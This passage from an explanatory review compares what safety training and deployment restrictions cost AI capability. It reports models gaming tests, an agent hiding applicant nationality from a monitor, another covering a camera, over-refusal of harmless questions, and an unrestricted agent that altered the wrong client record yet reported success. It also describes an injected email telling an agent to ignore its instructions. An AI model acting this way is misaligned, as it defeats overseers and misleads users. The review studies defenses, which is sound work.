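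The essay's economic argument also concerns the architectural cost, but in terms of time. Gwern appeals to Amdahl's law, which holds that speeding up one step of a process helps less and less as the other steps come to take up most of the time. Suppose an agent works on a task for ten minutes and a person then reviews it for ten. The task takes twice as long with the review as without it. If a better model needs only one minute and the review still takes ten, the task takes eleven times as long with the review.

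Reviewers can also make results worse. Gwern describes this happening in "advanced chess", where people play with the help of chess programs. At first, human players improved on the programs by choosing among their suggestions. As the programs got better, the humans' choices began to make the play worse, and from around 2007 human mistakes, including misclicks, decided more and more games.

Gwern's other main argument is that an AI that can choose its own data, run experiments and practice will end up more intelligent than one that learns from a fixed dataset. AlphaGo, for example, first learned to predict human moves in the board game Go, and became superhuman only after playing against itself. If a developer avoided such training for safety, the lost capability would count as part of the training tax. But the argument doesn't apply to restricting a finished model, because a model trained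 by acting in simulated environments keeps what it learned when it is deployed with read-only access. Some of Gwern's other examples, such as the attention mechanisms with which a network selects parts of its input, are inside the model, so restricting its tools doesn't remove them.

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes restricting the scope of each AI system. Many AI services would each do a bounded task, such as translating text or designing a circuit, and together they would cover everything a general agent could do. One of the services would develop new services. Drexler argues that this arrangement solves a range of problems "without sacrificing efficiency or generality", and that AGI agents therefore offer no compelling value.

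He mainly denies that narrow scope has an architectural cost for the system as a whole. In terms of the action-set argument, each service has few options, but the collection has them all. He also claims that training a system for a bounded task removes effort wasted on anything else, so the training tax of specialization should be zero or negative for that task.

The weak point is coordination, which Drexler treats as one more service. If that service can call the others and act on their results without a person in between, the collection contains an agent loop and performs well partly because it has few restrictions. If people have to connect the services, Gwern's argument about slow steps applies. Drexler writes that there is no bright line between safe services and unsafe agents.

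Drexler and Gwern disagree less about speed than their titles suggest. Drexler concedes that competition will favor AI control of fast, tactical decisions such as missile guidance and financial trading, which is also one of Gwern's examples. For strategic decisions, Drexler expects people to keep control without giving up much, because a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. He regards oversight as part of design work, which requires finding out what people want anyway. Gwern doubts that such oversight stays meaningful, because people who mostly accept a machine's choices lose the skill to check them. Drexler allows that a hurried decision maker could scan a menu of options and make a "quick, gut choice", but while this would take little time, it would also be a weak check.

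### As models improve

If Young is right, the training tax should fall with model size for skills that overlap with safety only by accident, and level off for skills such as persuasion. Building a larger model wouldn't remove the tax that remains, although that tax might be negative, meaning that safety training improves the skill.

The architectural cost has no such general trend. In the table above, it rises from −1 to 20 as the planner stops making mistakes, because the restriction then has no errors left to block and blocks only good plans. But the table holds the restricted score at 70, and a better model might also make better use of the options it still has. For example, it could write a function itself instead of downloading it. If that raised the restricted score to 88, the cost to a perfect planner would fall from 20 to 2. The cost stays high only for tasks where no permitted option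 can replace what the restriction removed.

Time spent waiting for approval is harder to recover. A better model doesn't make its reviewer read faster, so waiting takes up a larger share of the total time as the model gets faster, unless the model also needs fewer approvals or makes its plans easier to check. How much this matters depends on the work. A trading firm loses the trade if it waits ten minutes for approval, but an extra day makes almost no difference to a government's ten-year plan.

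## Experiments that change the training

To measure a training tax, researchers give a model the same tests under the same conditions before and after safety training. Published losses range from under one point to almost forty on a hundred-point scale. The choice of training data seems to explain much of that range, since the same model can lose a great deal with one safety dataset and fairly little with another.

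### Early measurements and first remedies

Askell and colleagues found only small taxes in 2021, but they had tested mild measures, a prompt and a version of it distilled into the model. A year later, Ouyang and colleagues saw InstructGPT's scores fall on several public tests after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). To counter this, they mixed some of the original pretraining task, predicting ordinary text, into the RLHF updates. Sun and colleagues note that replaying general data in this way can reduce the losses but takes more computing and adds settings to tune.

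Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, tracked how the alignment tax changed during training. They taught OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model, to follow instructions, and then trained it further for helpfulness and harmlessness. For each prompt, the model wrote several answers, a reward model picked the best one, and the model trained on that. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension got steadily worse. Scores on common-sense questions rose at first and then fell, so the tax there was negative early on, and its size depended on when training stopped.

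They then compared remedies. Some were ways of holding the model back, such as stopping early, penalizing large changes to the weights, or training only a small set of added weights (a method called LoRA). These reduced the tax, but they also reduced the reward. The best trade-off came from averaging the weights from before RLHF, θ₀, with the weights from after it, θ:

(1 − α)θ₀ + αθ

Setting α to 0 gives the old model and setting it to 1 gives the new one. Lin and colleagues argue that blending works because the two models rely on partly different features of the text, so the blend can use more features wherever the old and new tasks have something in common. They expected blending to help most in the early layers, which handle basic properties of words. When they averaged only the first third of the layers, both the reward and the test scores improved.

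Because of that result, they used a different α for each third of the network and applied the method to Zephyr-7B-β, an existing model trained with DPO. Reading comprehension rose from 37.5 to 38.9, translation from 36.6 to 37.2, and the model's win rate against GPT-4 from 8.1% to 9.3%. They write that their method has not fully eliminated the alignment tax.

In their experiments, replay did worse than averaging on two of three benchmarks, even with four times as much replayed pretraining text as RLHF data. They suggest that the replayed text was too small a sample, about 0.01% of the original pretraining data. Averaging is also more practical for outside developers, who often can't get the pretraining data but do have both sets of weights.

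### A loss of 31 points in reasoning models

Safety training can do much more damage to reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the reasoning model s1.1-32B separately on two safety datasets, using 1,000 examples from each and going through them five times. DirectRefusal, which they built, pairs each harmful question with a short, fixed thought and a flat refusal. SafeChain, from an earlier project, has long chains of thought.

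The tests were AIME24 (competition mathematics), MATH500 (also mathematics) and GPQA (graduate-level science). Average accuracy fell 30.9 points with DirectRefusal, from 63.4% to 32.5%, and 7.1 points with SafeChain, to 56.3%. The Qwen model from which s1.1-32B was made had scored 40.8% before any reasoning training, so DirectRefusal left s1.1-32B less accurate than the model had been before that training.

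The two datasets did not buy the same amount of safety, however. Huang and colleagues also gave each model 1,000 harmful prompts and counted the percentage that got a harmful answer. They repeated the experiment on two other reasoning models, using only GPQA to measure accuracy:

| Model | Measure | Before | DirectRefusal | SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | GPQA accuracy | 58.6 | 35.4 | 51.5 |
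| | Harmful answers | 60.4 | 0.8 | 30.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | GPQA accuracy | 55.6 | 40.4 | 54.6 |
| | Harmful answers | 50.7 | 6.3 | 42.1 |
| LIMO-32B | GPQA accuracy | 49.5 | 34.9 | 41.4 |
| | Harmful answers | 29.5 | 1.2 | 30.5 |

In the last row, SafeChain lowered LIMO-32B's accuracy by eight points and made the model no safer. The smaller average losses are somewhat uncertain because AIME24 has only 30 problems, and three of them account for nearly half of s1.1-32B's average loss under SafeChain. The large loss under DirectRefusal is much better supported, because accuracy on the 500 problems of MATH500 fell from 91.6% to 48.8%.

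Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seemed unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) goes further by defining the tax so that safety fine-tuning "will inevitably sacrifice model general performance". This definition rules out a negative tax, although no experiment had ruled one out.

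The difference between the two datasets suggests that a large part of the loss comes from how the examples are written. After five passes through examples with short, fixed thoughts, a model might learn to think briefly about everything, including mathematics. Huang and colleagues offered another explanation. The DeepSeek model lost only one point with SafeChain, whose text came from a related DeepSeek model, so they conjectured that training on text similar to a model's own does less damage.

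Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this conjecture in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. Before training, they asked the model to restate every safety example in its own words. They kept the original text if the restatement was longer than 5,000 tokens (word fragments) or if the model commented on the instruction instead of following it. They then fine-tuned s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of the model above, on either the original examples or the restated set.

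Training on the original DirectRefusal dataset lowered average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 57.8% to 18.5%. Training on the restated version lowered it to 48.7%, which reduces the alignment tax from 39.3 points to 9.1. Restating the dataset also lowered the average safety score from 99.5% to 96.3%. Restating a second dataset, R1-ACT, raised accuracy after training from 21.1% to 42.3% without changing the average safety score. Restating a third, STAR-1, raised accuracy by only 3.4 points.

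These results support the conjecture, although restating probably also replaced DirectRefusal's one fixed thought with more varied ones, so both explanations may be partly right. The absolute scores are harder to interpret. Before any safety training, s1.1-7B scored 28.7% on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, half of what the ordinary model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored. It may have run out of tokens, because it reasons at length and Xie and colleagues allowed 5,000 for the thinking and the answer together.

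They also found that ten examples were enough to make the model refuse harmful requests effectively. If the model already recognizes such requests and needs only a little training to decline them, much of the damage from training on a thousand examples may be avoidable.

### Changing the update or choosing the examples

The method that Sun and colleagues propose leaves the safety data alone and changes what the model does with them. At each training step, the safety examples produce a gradient, *g*, which gives the direction in which to adjust the weights. The method also computes gradients on small samples of general material, one for helpfulness and one for truthfulness, with 100 to 200 examples each. It then removes from *g* whatever lies along those directions:

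*g′* = *g* − *U*(*U*ᵀ*g*)

The columns of *U* are perpendicular unit vectors that span the general gradients. A small enough step along *g′* leaves the model's error on the general material unchanged. This is Young's idea of removing the part of a push that affects a skill, applied to the weights. The directions shift as the model changes, so the method recomputes *U* every few steps.

Their experiments put this method alongside the older remedies. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before and after DPO. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, MMLU tests general knowledge, and StrongReject tests whether it resists harmful requests:

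| Training | IFEval | MMLU | StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3 | 71.1 | 56.6 |
| DPO | 41.2 | 66.2 | 97.7 |
| DPO with replayed general data | 64.5 | 71.4 | 57.3 |
| DPO with averaged weights | 63.4 | 70.4 | 73.2 |
| DPO with LoRA | 59.0 | 69.6 | 87.4 |
| DPO with gradient projection | 63.8 | 71.6 | 85.9 |

Replay did very well in the first two columns, but the third shows that it almost completely prevented the model from becoming safer. Projection recovered 22.6 of the 26.1 points that the model had lost on IFEval after DPO, but gave up about 12 points on StrongReject. To show that one method has a lower tax than another, a study would have to compare them at the same level of safety. The paper's headline figure, an average gain across all the tests, can't show this because it adds safety gains to capability losses.

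The same runs provide evidence on two of Young's predictions. DPO lowered scores by 26 points on IFEval but only 5 on MMLU, which fits the idea that safety overlaps with some skills more than others. The evidence on model size is mixed. For Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, DPO without projection lowered IFEval scores by 6.5, 2.2 and 1.1 points, so the loss shrank as model size increased. Supervised fine-tuning lowered them by 5.4, 3.3 and 7.0 points, with no such trend.

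Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, keep standard DPO and throw out most of the examples. Each example pairs a preferred answer with a rejected one, and they score it on three kinds of risk:

- The starting model already has a strong view about the pair. If it agrees with the human raters, the example teaches it little, and if it disagrees, the training has to overturn something it learned earlier.
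- The two answers differ greatly in length, so that length dominates the update.
- The example uses much the same vocabulary as general-purpose training material, so its updates may collide with existing skills.

To check the scores, they sorted the examples into fifths by each kind of risk and trained a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each fifth. Training on the fifth with the strongest prior views lowered the model's results on general tests by 3.5 points, compared with 0.1 points for the fifth with the weakest. Length difference had a similar but smaller effect. The model learned less about people's preferences from examples with more shared vocabulary, but shared vocabulary did little to predict how much the model forgot.

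Training on the full set of harmlessness examples lowered the model's general average by 5.4 points. Training on the 5% with the lowest combined risk lowered it by only 0.9, but a random 5% lowered it by 1.1, so almost all of the improvement came from using less data. Selection made more difference to what the model learned. On held-out pairs, the share in which the model gave the preferred answer a higher probability rose by 10.8 points with the selected examples, 7.0 with the random ones and 8.7 with the full set. This measures agreement with human raters, and a model could score well on it and still comply with harmful requests.

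### Safety training before fine-tuning

All of these methods start from a finished model. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tried to influence the model earlier, while it was still learning from general text. That text includes a good deal of fiction and commentary about AI systems that turn against people, and they hypothesized that a model learns expectations about how an AI behaves from it.

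Researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The training data for one of them combined the usual web text with synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems face high-stakes choices and behave well. Each test question offered two actions, one of them misaligned but tempting, such as avoiding a shutdown. The model trained without the synthetic documents chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the model trained with them did so 9% of the time. On questions for which the researchers had written no documents, the figures were 40% and 6%. The gap remained after both models received the same fine-tuning. When a prompt then told them to be helpful, honest and harmless, they chose the misaligned action 34% and 9% of the time.

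After fine-tuning, the average score on seven capability tests was 0.49 for the ordinary model and 0.45 for the one trained with the extra documents. When Tice and colleagues added the documents only near the end of pretraining or just after it, the average was 0.47 in both cases. They call the safety tax minimal, but losses on some individual tests were larger. Accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 0.66 to 0.55 in the model trained on the documents throughout, and the two late versions lost six points on MMLU. A later study that used one of these models as its baseline would miss these losses.

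It is hard to tell how much of this is chance, because the researchers trained only one model of each kind and couldn't measure how much scores vary between identical training runs. They trained only one because each model took about 20,000 hours of computing on high-end chips. The models are also small and much less capable than the leading ones, and choosing between two written options is very different from acting well.

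### Negative taxes and what they rest on

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind the projection method above, claim in *SAVeR²* to have effectively eliminated the tax on reasoning. They train reasoning models by reinforcement learning on safety problems and on mathematics, coding and general questions at the same time. They also use a form of projection. The earlier method removes every part of the safety update that would affect the protected skills, whereas theirs removes only the parts that would make reasoning worse. It keeps the parts that would improve reasoning, so the tax could in principle be negative.

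The average score on five general tests rose from 45.9 to 47.4 in the model with 1.5 billion parameters and from 73.4 to 73.8 in the one with 14 billion, but fell from 65.5 to 64.8 in the one with 7 billion. For the full-size DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, the paper reports only one general test, MMLU, on which the score fell from 86.6 to 85.3. Safety improved greatly in the three smaller models. For example, the average safety score of the 7-billion-parameter model rose from 44.0 to 92.8.

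The losses are small, but the gains are weak evidence of a negative tax. In the 14-billion-parameter model, one additional solved AIME24 problem contributes more than the whole average gain. In the smallest model, nearly all of the gain comes from one coding test, HumanEval. The safety training also included reasoning practice, and when Sun, Liu and colleagues left it out for the 7-billion-parameter model, its mathematics and coding scores were two to four points lower. This practice alone might have raised the smaller models' scores. A control model given only the extra reasoning practice would show whether it did.

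The general tests also don't measure how often a model refuses harmless questions that look dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer. On benchmarks of such questions, the 7-billion-parameter model refused about 5% before safety training and 48% afterwards. Adding harmless examples to the training reduced this to 22%. The safety scores show that the model in the main comparison, which lost an average of 0.7 points, is the version that refused 48%. The training tax is therefore close to zero if V is the average of the general tests, but more than 40 points if V is the share of these harmless questions that the model answers.

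Better-supported negative taxes tend to appear on single skills. In the gradient projection experiments, the Llama model's accuracy on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, rose from 1.9% to 3.1% after DPO, although both figures are very low. Lin and colleagues also observed an early rise in common-sense scores. None of these experiments ran the models in an agent loop, where Li and Zhao found substantial losses from a different kind of safety training.

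### Myopic training

MONA, Farquhar and colleagues' proposal for training agents with a myopic objective, changes which consequences of an action count towards that action's reward, whereas the safety measures discussed so far were sets of training examples. The experiment therefore compares two ways of training the same model.

Suppose an agent is in state *sᵢ* at step *i* and takes action *aᵢ*. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains it to maximize

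*r*(*sᵢ*, *aᵢ*) + E[γ*r*(*sᵢ₊₁*, *aᵢ₊₁*) + γ²*r*(*sᵢ₊₂*, *aᵢ₊₂*) + …]

Here E stands for an expected value, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the discount on later rewards. A purely myopic objective keeps only the first term:

*r*(*sᵢ*, *aᵢ*)

An agent trained this way has no incentive to prepare anything, good or bad. MONA puts foresight back by adding an overseer's approval, *r*ᴬ, to the immediate reward, *r*ᴵ:

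*r*ᴵ(*sᵢ*, *aᵢ*) + *r*ᴬ(*sᵢ*, *aᵢ*)

The overseer has to judge how useful an action will be without seeing what it actually leads to.

The experiment in which a model writes tests and then code to pass them shows how MONA differs from ordinary training. Suppose, using hypothetical numbers, that easy and thorough tests both earn 1 point for being correct, and that the code then earns 1 point against easy tests but only 0.7 against thorough ones. With no discounting, ordinary training credits the easy tests with 2 points and the thorough ones with 1.7, so the model learns to write easy tests. Under MONA, the test-writing step earns 1 point either way, so training doesn't favor easy tests.

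Only MONA's training is myopic, so a developer can still put the trained model in an agent loop of any length. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to language models, which train by predicting one token at a time and still write coherent paragraphs. If a MONA-trained agent runs for two hundred turns and performs worse than an ordinarily trained agent in the same loop, the difference is a training tax.

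### Three tests of MONA

In the test-writing experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for each simple Python problem. Another language model judged whether the tests were valid and correct but, by design, not whether they covered the problem. The researchers ran ordinary training and MONA ten times each with the same rewards. The MONA models earned less measured reward but did better on the held-out tests, and the difference in objective explains both results.

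The apparent tax on the measured reward is an artifact of the metric, because the ordinary model scored higher by making the test it was graded on easier. The same could happen with any benchmark that a model can game. The experiment was somewhat contrived, since the researchers had to tell the model that it was a "bad programmer" so that training had something to improve.

In the second experiment, the model reviewed made-up loan applications. It first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, while a monitor penalized any mention of it, and then made its decision from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The ordinarily trained model learned to convey nationality through its tone, which the monitor missed. It described a Welsh applicant's finances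 neutrally and an otherwise identical English applicant's with suspicion. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, the model's score fell sharply.

The MONA model did not use nationality, and it scored about as high as possible without it. Unlike in the coding experiment, the ordinary model's extra accuracy was real in that it matched more of the correct answers. If V is the number of correct decisions, MONA has a training tax here. But the lender had asked for decisions that ignore nationality, and would presumably see the lower accuracy as a necessary result of following that rule.

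The third experiment used a simple grid on which an agent pushes blocks into a hole. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a block going in. The agent is supposed to push in one block, but it can earn a second reward by first covering the camera with a block. Agents trained to plan far enough ahead learned to cover the camera. The MONA agent, with a good approval signal, pushed in one block and stopped, which took several moves even though its objective covered only one step ahead.

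This experiment also shows most directly when MONA might reduce performance. The researchers added random errors to the approval signal to imitate a poor overseer. As the errors grew, agents with short horizons began to fail at the task altogether, and agents needed longer horizons to perform well. Even with large errors, some intermediate horizon gave good performance without any cheating. The alignment tax therefore depends partly on how well the overseer can judge an action in advance.

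Farquhar and colleagues tried to improve those judgments in the loan experiment by playing out the rest of the task, with a frozen copy of a model making the final decision, and basing the approval on the result. The agent again learned to hide nationality in its summaries, because doing so influenced the frozen model. They expect that, in general, making approval depend more on actual outcomes will increase measured rewards but reduce safety.

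### The cost its designers expect

Farquhar and colleagues write that a MONA agent will earn less reward than an ordinary one "almost by definition", because ordinary training maximizes total reward and MONA does not. Whether people lose anything they want depends on how well the reward matches what they want. The loss would be real in the board game Go, where winning is well defined. AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would not have approved of it in advance, so MONA would probably never have taught it.

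They still think that MONA could produce agents better than any human at a task, since an overseer can often recognize a good plan they couldn't have come up with. The performance loss should be largest where people can't recognize the best strategies even when they see them. None of the three experiments contained such a strategy, so they don't show how large that loss would be.

The researchers advise against using MONA for current systems. Today's agents do limited harm when they cheat, and developers can usually detect the cheating and correct the reward, so better monitoring should come first. They make an exception where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable and the developer doesn't trust the monitor to catch them. They warn that training against a weak monitor can teach a model to evade it. The loan experiment is not clear evidence of this effect, because the ordinarily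 trained model hid nationality in its summaries even in a run where the researchers had accidentally rewarded it for mentioning nationality.

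## Experiments that restrict the deployment and keep the model

When researchers restrict an agent without changing its model, some agents complete two fifths fewer tasks, while others complete more than before. Much of this variation depends on how closely the restriction fits the task and whether the comparison counts human help.

Most of the experiments come from computer security and test defenses against prompt injection. They mainly use finished commercial models, so they cover only the safety-trained row of the earlier two-by-two table.

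### How information-flow control works

Prompt injection works because an agent receives its user's request and any outside material as text in the same context. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarize recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One of the emails tells the agent to ignore its instructions and forward the top email in the mailbox to an attacker. Safety training can make the agent less likely to obey, but can't guarantee that it never will.

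Information-flow control puts the guarantee in software outside the model. The software labels every piece of data and updates the labels as the agent works. An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and anything the agent derives from both kinds is untrusted. A confidentiality label lists who may read the data. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may receive a summary of both.

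Before the agent takes a consequential action, such as making a payment, the software checks the labels against a rule. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses two rules. The first permits an action if the agent chose it before any untrusted text entered its context. The second permits sending data if every recipient is allowed to read it. Payments and similar actions must satisfy the first rule, while actions that send data out need to satisfy only one of the two. If an action fails this check, the software blocks it or asks a person.

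This gate can block a lot of legitimate work. Once the agent has read one outside email, its whole context counts as untrusted, and every later payment triggers the gate even if the email was harmless. FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues, reduces the problem by hiding untrusted text in variables. The planning model sees only the variable's name, which it can pass to a tool without reading the contents. A second model with no tools can read the text and return an answer in a fixed format. If that isn't enough, the planner can open the variable, but its context is then labelled untrusted. Another system, CaMeL, is stricter. According to Kolluri and colleagues, its plan can't depend on anything the tools return during the task.

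The restriction therefore reduces performance mainly on tasks where the agent must read something before it knows what to do. For example, an agent can upvote a forum post without reading it, but it has to read a to-do list to complete the items on it.

### Counting completed tasks and approvals

Kolluri and colleagues tested several designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, Slack messaging, travel and office tasks. They introduced two measures that take human approvals into account. The first, TCR@k, is the task completion rate with at most *k* human approvals per task:

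TCR@k = (tasks completed with *k* or fewer approvals) ÷ (all tasks)

The second is the approval load, the total number of approvals across all completed tasks. Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks. It completes four without approval, three with one approval each and one with five approvals, and it fails the other two. Its TCR@0 is 40%, TCR@1 is 70%, and TCR@5 is 80%. Its approval load is 3 + 5 = 8.

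The researchers ran the agents without attacks or human participants, let every action proceed, and counted the actions that would have needed approval. They assumed that a person would have approved each one.

The experiment compared four agents. The basic agent has to ask before every consequential action. The second uses labels and asks only when an action would break the rules. The third is FIDES. The fourth, PRUDENTIA, builds on FIDES and also tells the planner the rules. Its tool descriptions state which rule applies to each tool, and it must explain why it needs to open a variable before opening it. PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to endorse text, which relabels it as trusted. If an email contains ten errands, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions.

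The table gives the results for OpenAI's model o3-mini, averaged over five runs. The first three columns of figures are percentages of tasks completed:

| Agent | No approvals | At most one | Unlimited | Approval load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 24.3 | 54.4 | 62.5 | 48.2 |
| Information-flow control | 35.5 | 58.8 | 62.5 | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1 | 60.8 | 64.3 | 18.8 |
| PRUDENTIA | 59.1 | 66.1 | 69.8 | 16.4 |

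The weights are the same in every row, so a change in the software around the model more than doubled the share of tasks completed without approval. The first two agents score the same with unlimited approvals because the only thing the added labels change is when the agent has to ask for approval.

The approval load is a less reliable measure than TCR@k. It leaves out failed tasks, and in most of those Kolluri and colleagues saw agents repeatedly attempt actions that broke the rules. It also counts an endorsement as one approval, although checking a long email for hidden instructions is harder than checking one payment.

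### The mismatched baseline

Earlier work reported that deterministic defenses such as CaMeL and FIDES reduced task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%. Kolluri and colleagues argue that these comparisons were mismatched because the restricted agents were tested without any human approvals, while the unrestricted agents could take any action, as if a person had approved everything.

With o3-mini, the measured effect of FIDES on task completion depends on how many approvals each agent gets. FIDES without approvals completes 50.1% of tasks and the basic agent with unlimited approvals completes 62.5%, so FIDES seems to lower completion by 12.4 percentage points. When neither agent gets approvals, FIDES completes 25.8 points more than the basic agent. When both get as many as they need, it leads by 1.8 points, which is within the variation between runs.

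Whether the old figures were inflated depends on what the user would otherwise have deployed. An agent with no approval gate would also complete 62.5% of these tasks, and it would need no approvals. For someone who would otherwise let the agent run freely, the architectural cost of FIDES is therefore 12.4 points. Kolluri and colleagues use a different baseline, the practice of products such as GitHub Copilot, which by default asks for approval before actions that do more than read. Compared with that, information-flow control is a milder gate, and the gain is real. An unguarded agent is exposed to attack, but this doesn't change how many tasks it completes when nobody attacks it.

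Costa and colleagues originally reported that under policy enforcement, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner with GPT-4o and 16% more with o1. The basic planner must have been under enforcement too, because in the later experiment FIDES with GPT-4o completed 50.3% of tasks without approvals, compared with 72.2% for an unrestricted agent. The 8% is therefore a gain over a cruder restriction and doesn't show a negative architectural cost.

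Costa and colleagues also turned off the policy checks and found that FIDES completed 6.3% fewer tasks than the basic planner. Since neither agent was being blocked, this loss comes from the added difficulty of working with hidden text. For CaMeL, Kolluri and colleagues cite only the combined figure of up to 30%, which also compares a system at zero approvals with an agent that never needs approval.

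The stricter comparison, against an agent that runs freely, is still worth making. This table shows the percentage of tasks that each restricted agent completed without approvals:

| Model | Unrestricted | Information-flow control | FIDES | PRUDENTIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.2 | 38.4 | 50.3 | 42.5 |
| o3-mini | 62.5 | 35.5 | 50.1 | 59.1 |
| o4-mini | 70.1 | 42.5 | 53.2 | 59.4 |
| GPT-5 | 72.3 | 43.4 | 57.1 | 72.7 |

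Plain information-flow control lowers every model's performance by 27 to 34 points, and GPT-5 does no better than the others. With PRUDENTIA, the loss falls from about 30 points for GPT-4o to roughly zero for GPT-5. The stronger model helped only when the agent knew the rules and had permitted ways to work around them, which fits the theoretical argument that a better model can make more use of the options it still has.

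GPT-4o had trouble using the hidden variables. Even with unlimited approvals, it completed only 56.3% of tasks under FIDES, so most of its drop in task completion came from the more complicated workflow rather than from blocked actions. Kolluri and colleagues found that reasoning models handle this complexity better.

The near-zero figure for GPT-5 somewhat understates the safety cost, because PRUDENTIA also adds a planning tool and worked examples, which might help an agent whatever the rules are. With every action approved, PRUDENTIA completes 80.0% of tasks with GPT-5, against 72.3% for the basic agent. Its completion rate falls by 7.3 percentage points when it can't get any approvals.

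### Permissions that fit the task

Many gates check each action against a list of permissions instead of tracking labels. In one such gate, Progent, a model writes a policy for each task that allows only the tools and arguments the task should need, and fixed rules then check every call. *NOMOS* (2026) tested Progent on AgentDojo's banking tasks. The attack success rate fell from 46.5% to 5.6%, but the task completion rate without attacks fell by 16.7 points, because a policy written for a single request is sometimes too narrow for it.

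Progent did much worse in *INFUSE* (2026), which adapted it to command-line agents. Three of the four models with utility measurements lost 64–75% of their original performance, with no measurable improvement in security. *INFUSE* limits this conclusion to its own adaptation. A single shell command can read files, change them and contact a server, so a short list of allowed calls may be poorly suited to command-line work.

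A user can correct a list of permissions that is too narrow. In *ClawGuard*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) also derive permissions from the user's request, but the user confirms them before the agent calls its first tool and decides unclear cases during the task. They report no loss of utility on benchmarks of operating-system, web and coding tasks. However, the user has to do some of the work of getting the permissions right.

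*SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on fit. It studies skills, reusable packages of instructions and scripts that people install to extend an agent. One such skill analyzes a code repository and can send its report to an outside server. Sending the report is part of the job if the user asks for it to be shared, but not if the user asks only for a local summary.

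Wu and colleagues took 95 skills in which they had found excessive actions of this sort, and compared two remedies on 249 legitimate tasks. One was to delete every action that had been excessive in some task. The other, their own method, kept the action but allowed it only when the current request called for it:

| | Tasks completed | Same output as before |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting the action | 144 of 249 | 130 of 249 |
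| Allowing it only when the task needs it | 249 of 249 | 236 of 249 |

Deletion lowered task completion by 42 points because an action that is excessive in one task is often essential in another. The task-specific limits did not reduce the number of completed tasks, but they left 54 of the original 472 excessive uses. Some remained because the limits are partly written instructions, which an agent can overlook in a long context.

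The perfect score probably overstates how well the method would do on new requests. Wu and colleagues generated tasks from each skill's own structure and used them to set the limits on when an action is allowed. The 249 tasks in the final test appear to come from the same set, so the limits had in effect been fitted to the test.

Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *SkillGuard*, set permissions for each skill rather than for each task, and found a fairly small loss. Their system blocks any action that needs a permission the skill hasn't declared. Task success fell from 87.1% to 80.6%, and the whole drop came from one of three products:

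| Product and model | Without SkillGuard | With SkillGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39 of 42 | 39 of 42 |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.4-mini | 40 of 41 | 32 of 41 |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29 of 41 | 29 of 41 |

The loss was small partly because the permission lists were good. Two of the researchers independently read each skill, could run it to see how it worked, and wrote lists averaging 7.4 permissions. This work would be hard to repeat across a marketplace with more than a million skills. If a list left out a needed permission, Codex could lose a legitimate step. The test also approved every declared permission automatically, which removed another possible source of failure.

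Every run included an attack, so these figures don't isolate the architectural cost. SkillGuard could have made the agent fail some tasks by blocking legitimate steps and helped it complete others by keeping it away from the injected instructions. A run without attacks would separate the two effects.

### When restricted agents complete more

In some cases, a restriction raises performance because it protects the agent from attacks. Kolluri and colleagues also tested PRUDENTIA on WASP, a benchmark in which agents use simulated copies of Reddit and GitLab that contain injected instructions. On the Reddit tasks, o3-mini completed 25.0% as a basic agent and 58.3% with PRUDENTIA, which needed no approvals. The injected text often confused the basic agent, but PRUDENTIA's planner never received it. The architectural cost is clearly negative here, but users only asked the agent to upvote or comment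 on a post, which doesn't require reading anything untrusted.

In *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI*, Sohail and Haider (2026) make the broader claim that removing safety layers made an agent less useful even without attackers. They tested GPT-4o-mini in an application that companies use to manage client records. Each action the agent could take had a typed contract, which specified the inputs it needed, who could run it and how to validate it. The software showed the restricted agent only the actions its user was allowed to take, checked the agent's inputs, and held sensitive workflows until a person confirmed them. The researchers then switched off these three layers and ran the same scenarios again.

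The restricted agent completed 23 of 25 tasks and the unrestricted one 17. The unrestricted agent also made two changes to the wrong client's records. In one scenario, a user asked for John's phone number to be updated when three clients had that name. The unrestricted agent picked the wrong one and reported success, whereas the restricted agent listed all three and asked which one the user meant.

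The results on 25 tasks suggest that the difference isn't pure luck. The breakdown by type of task implies that the restricted agent completed everything the unrestricted one did, plus six more. If the restrictions had no effect, all six differences would favor the same agent about one time in 32. But each scenario ran only once per condition, and Sohail and Haider chose the scenarios to provoke failures. Three of the six extra successes came from ambiguous requests, two from multi-step workflows and only one from routine work. The difference should be much smaller for a company whose requests are mostly routine.

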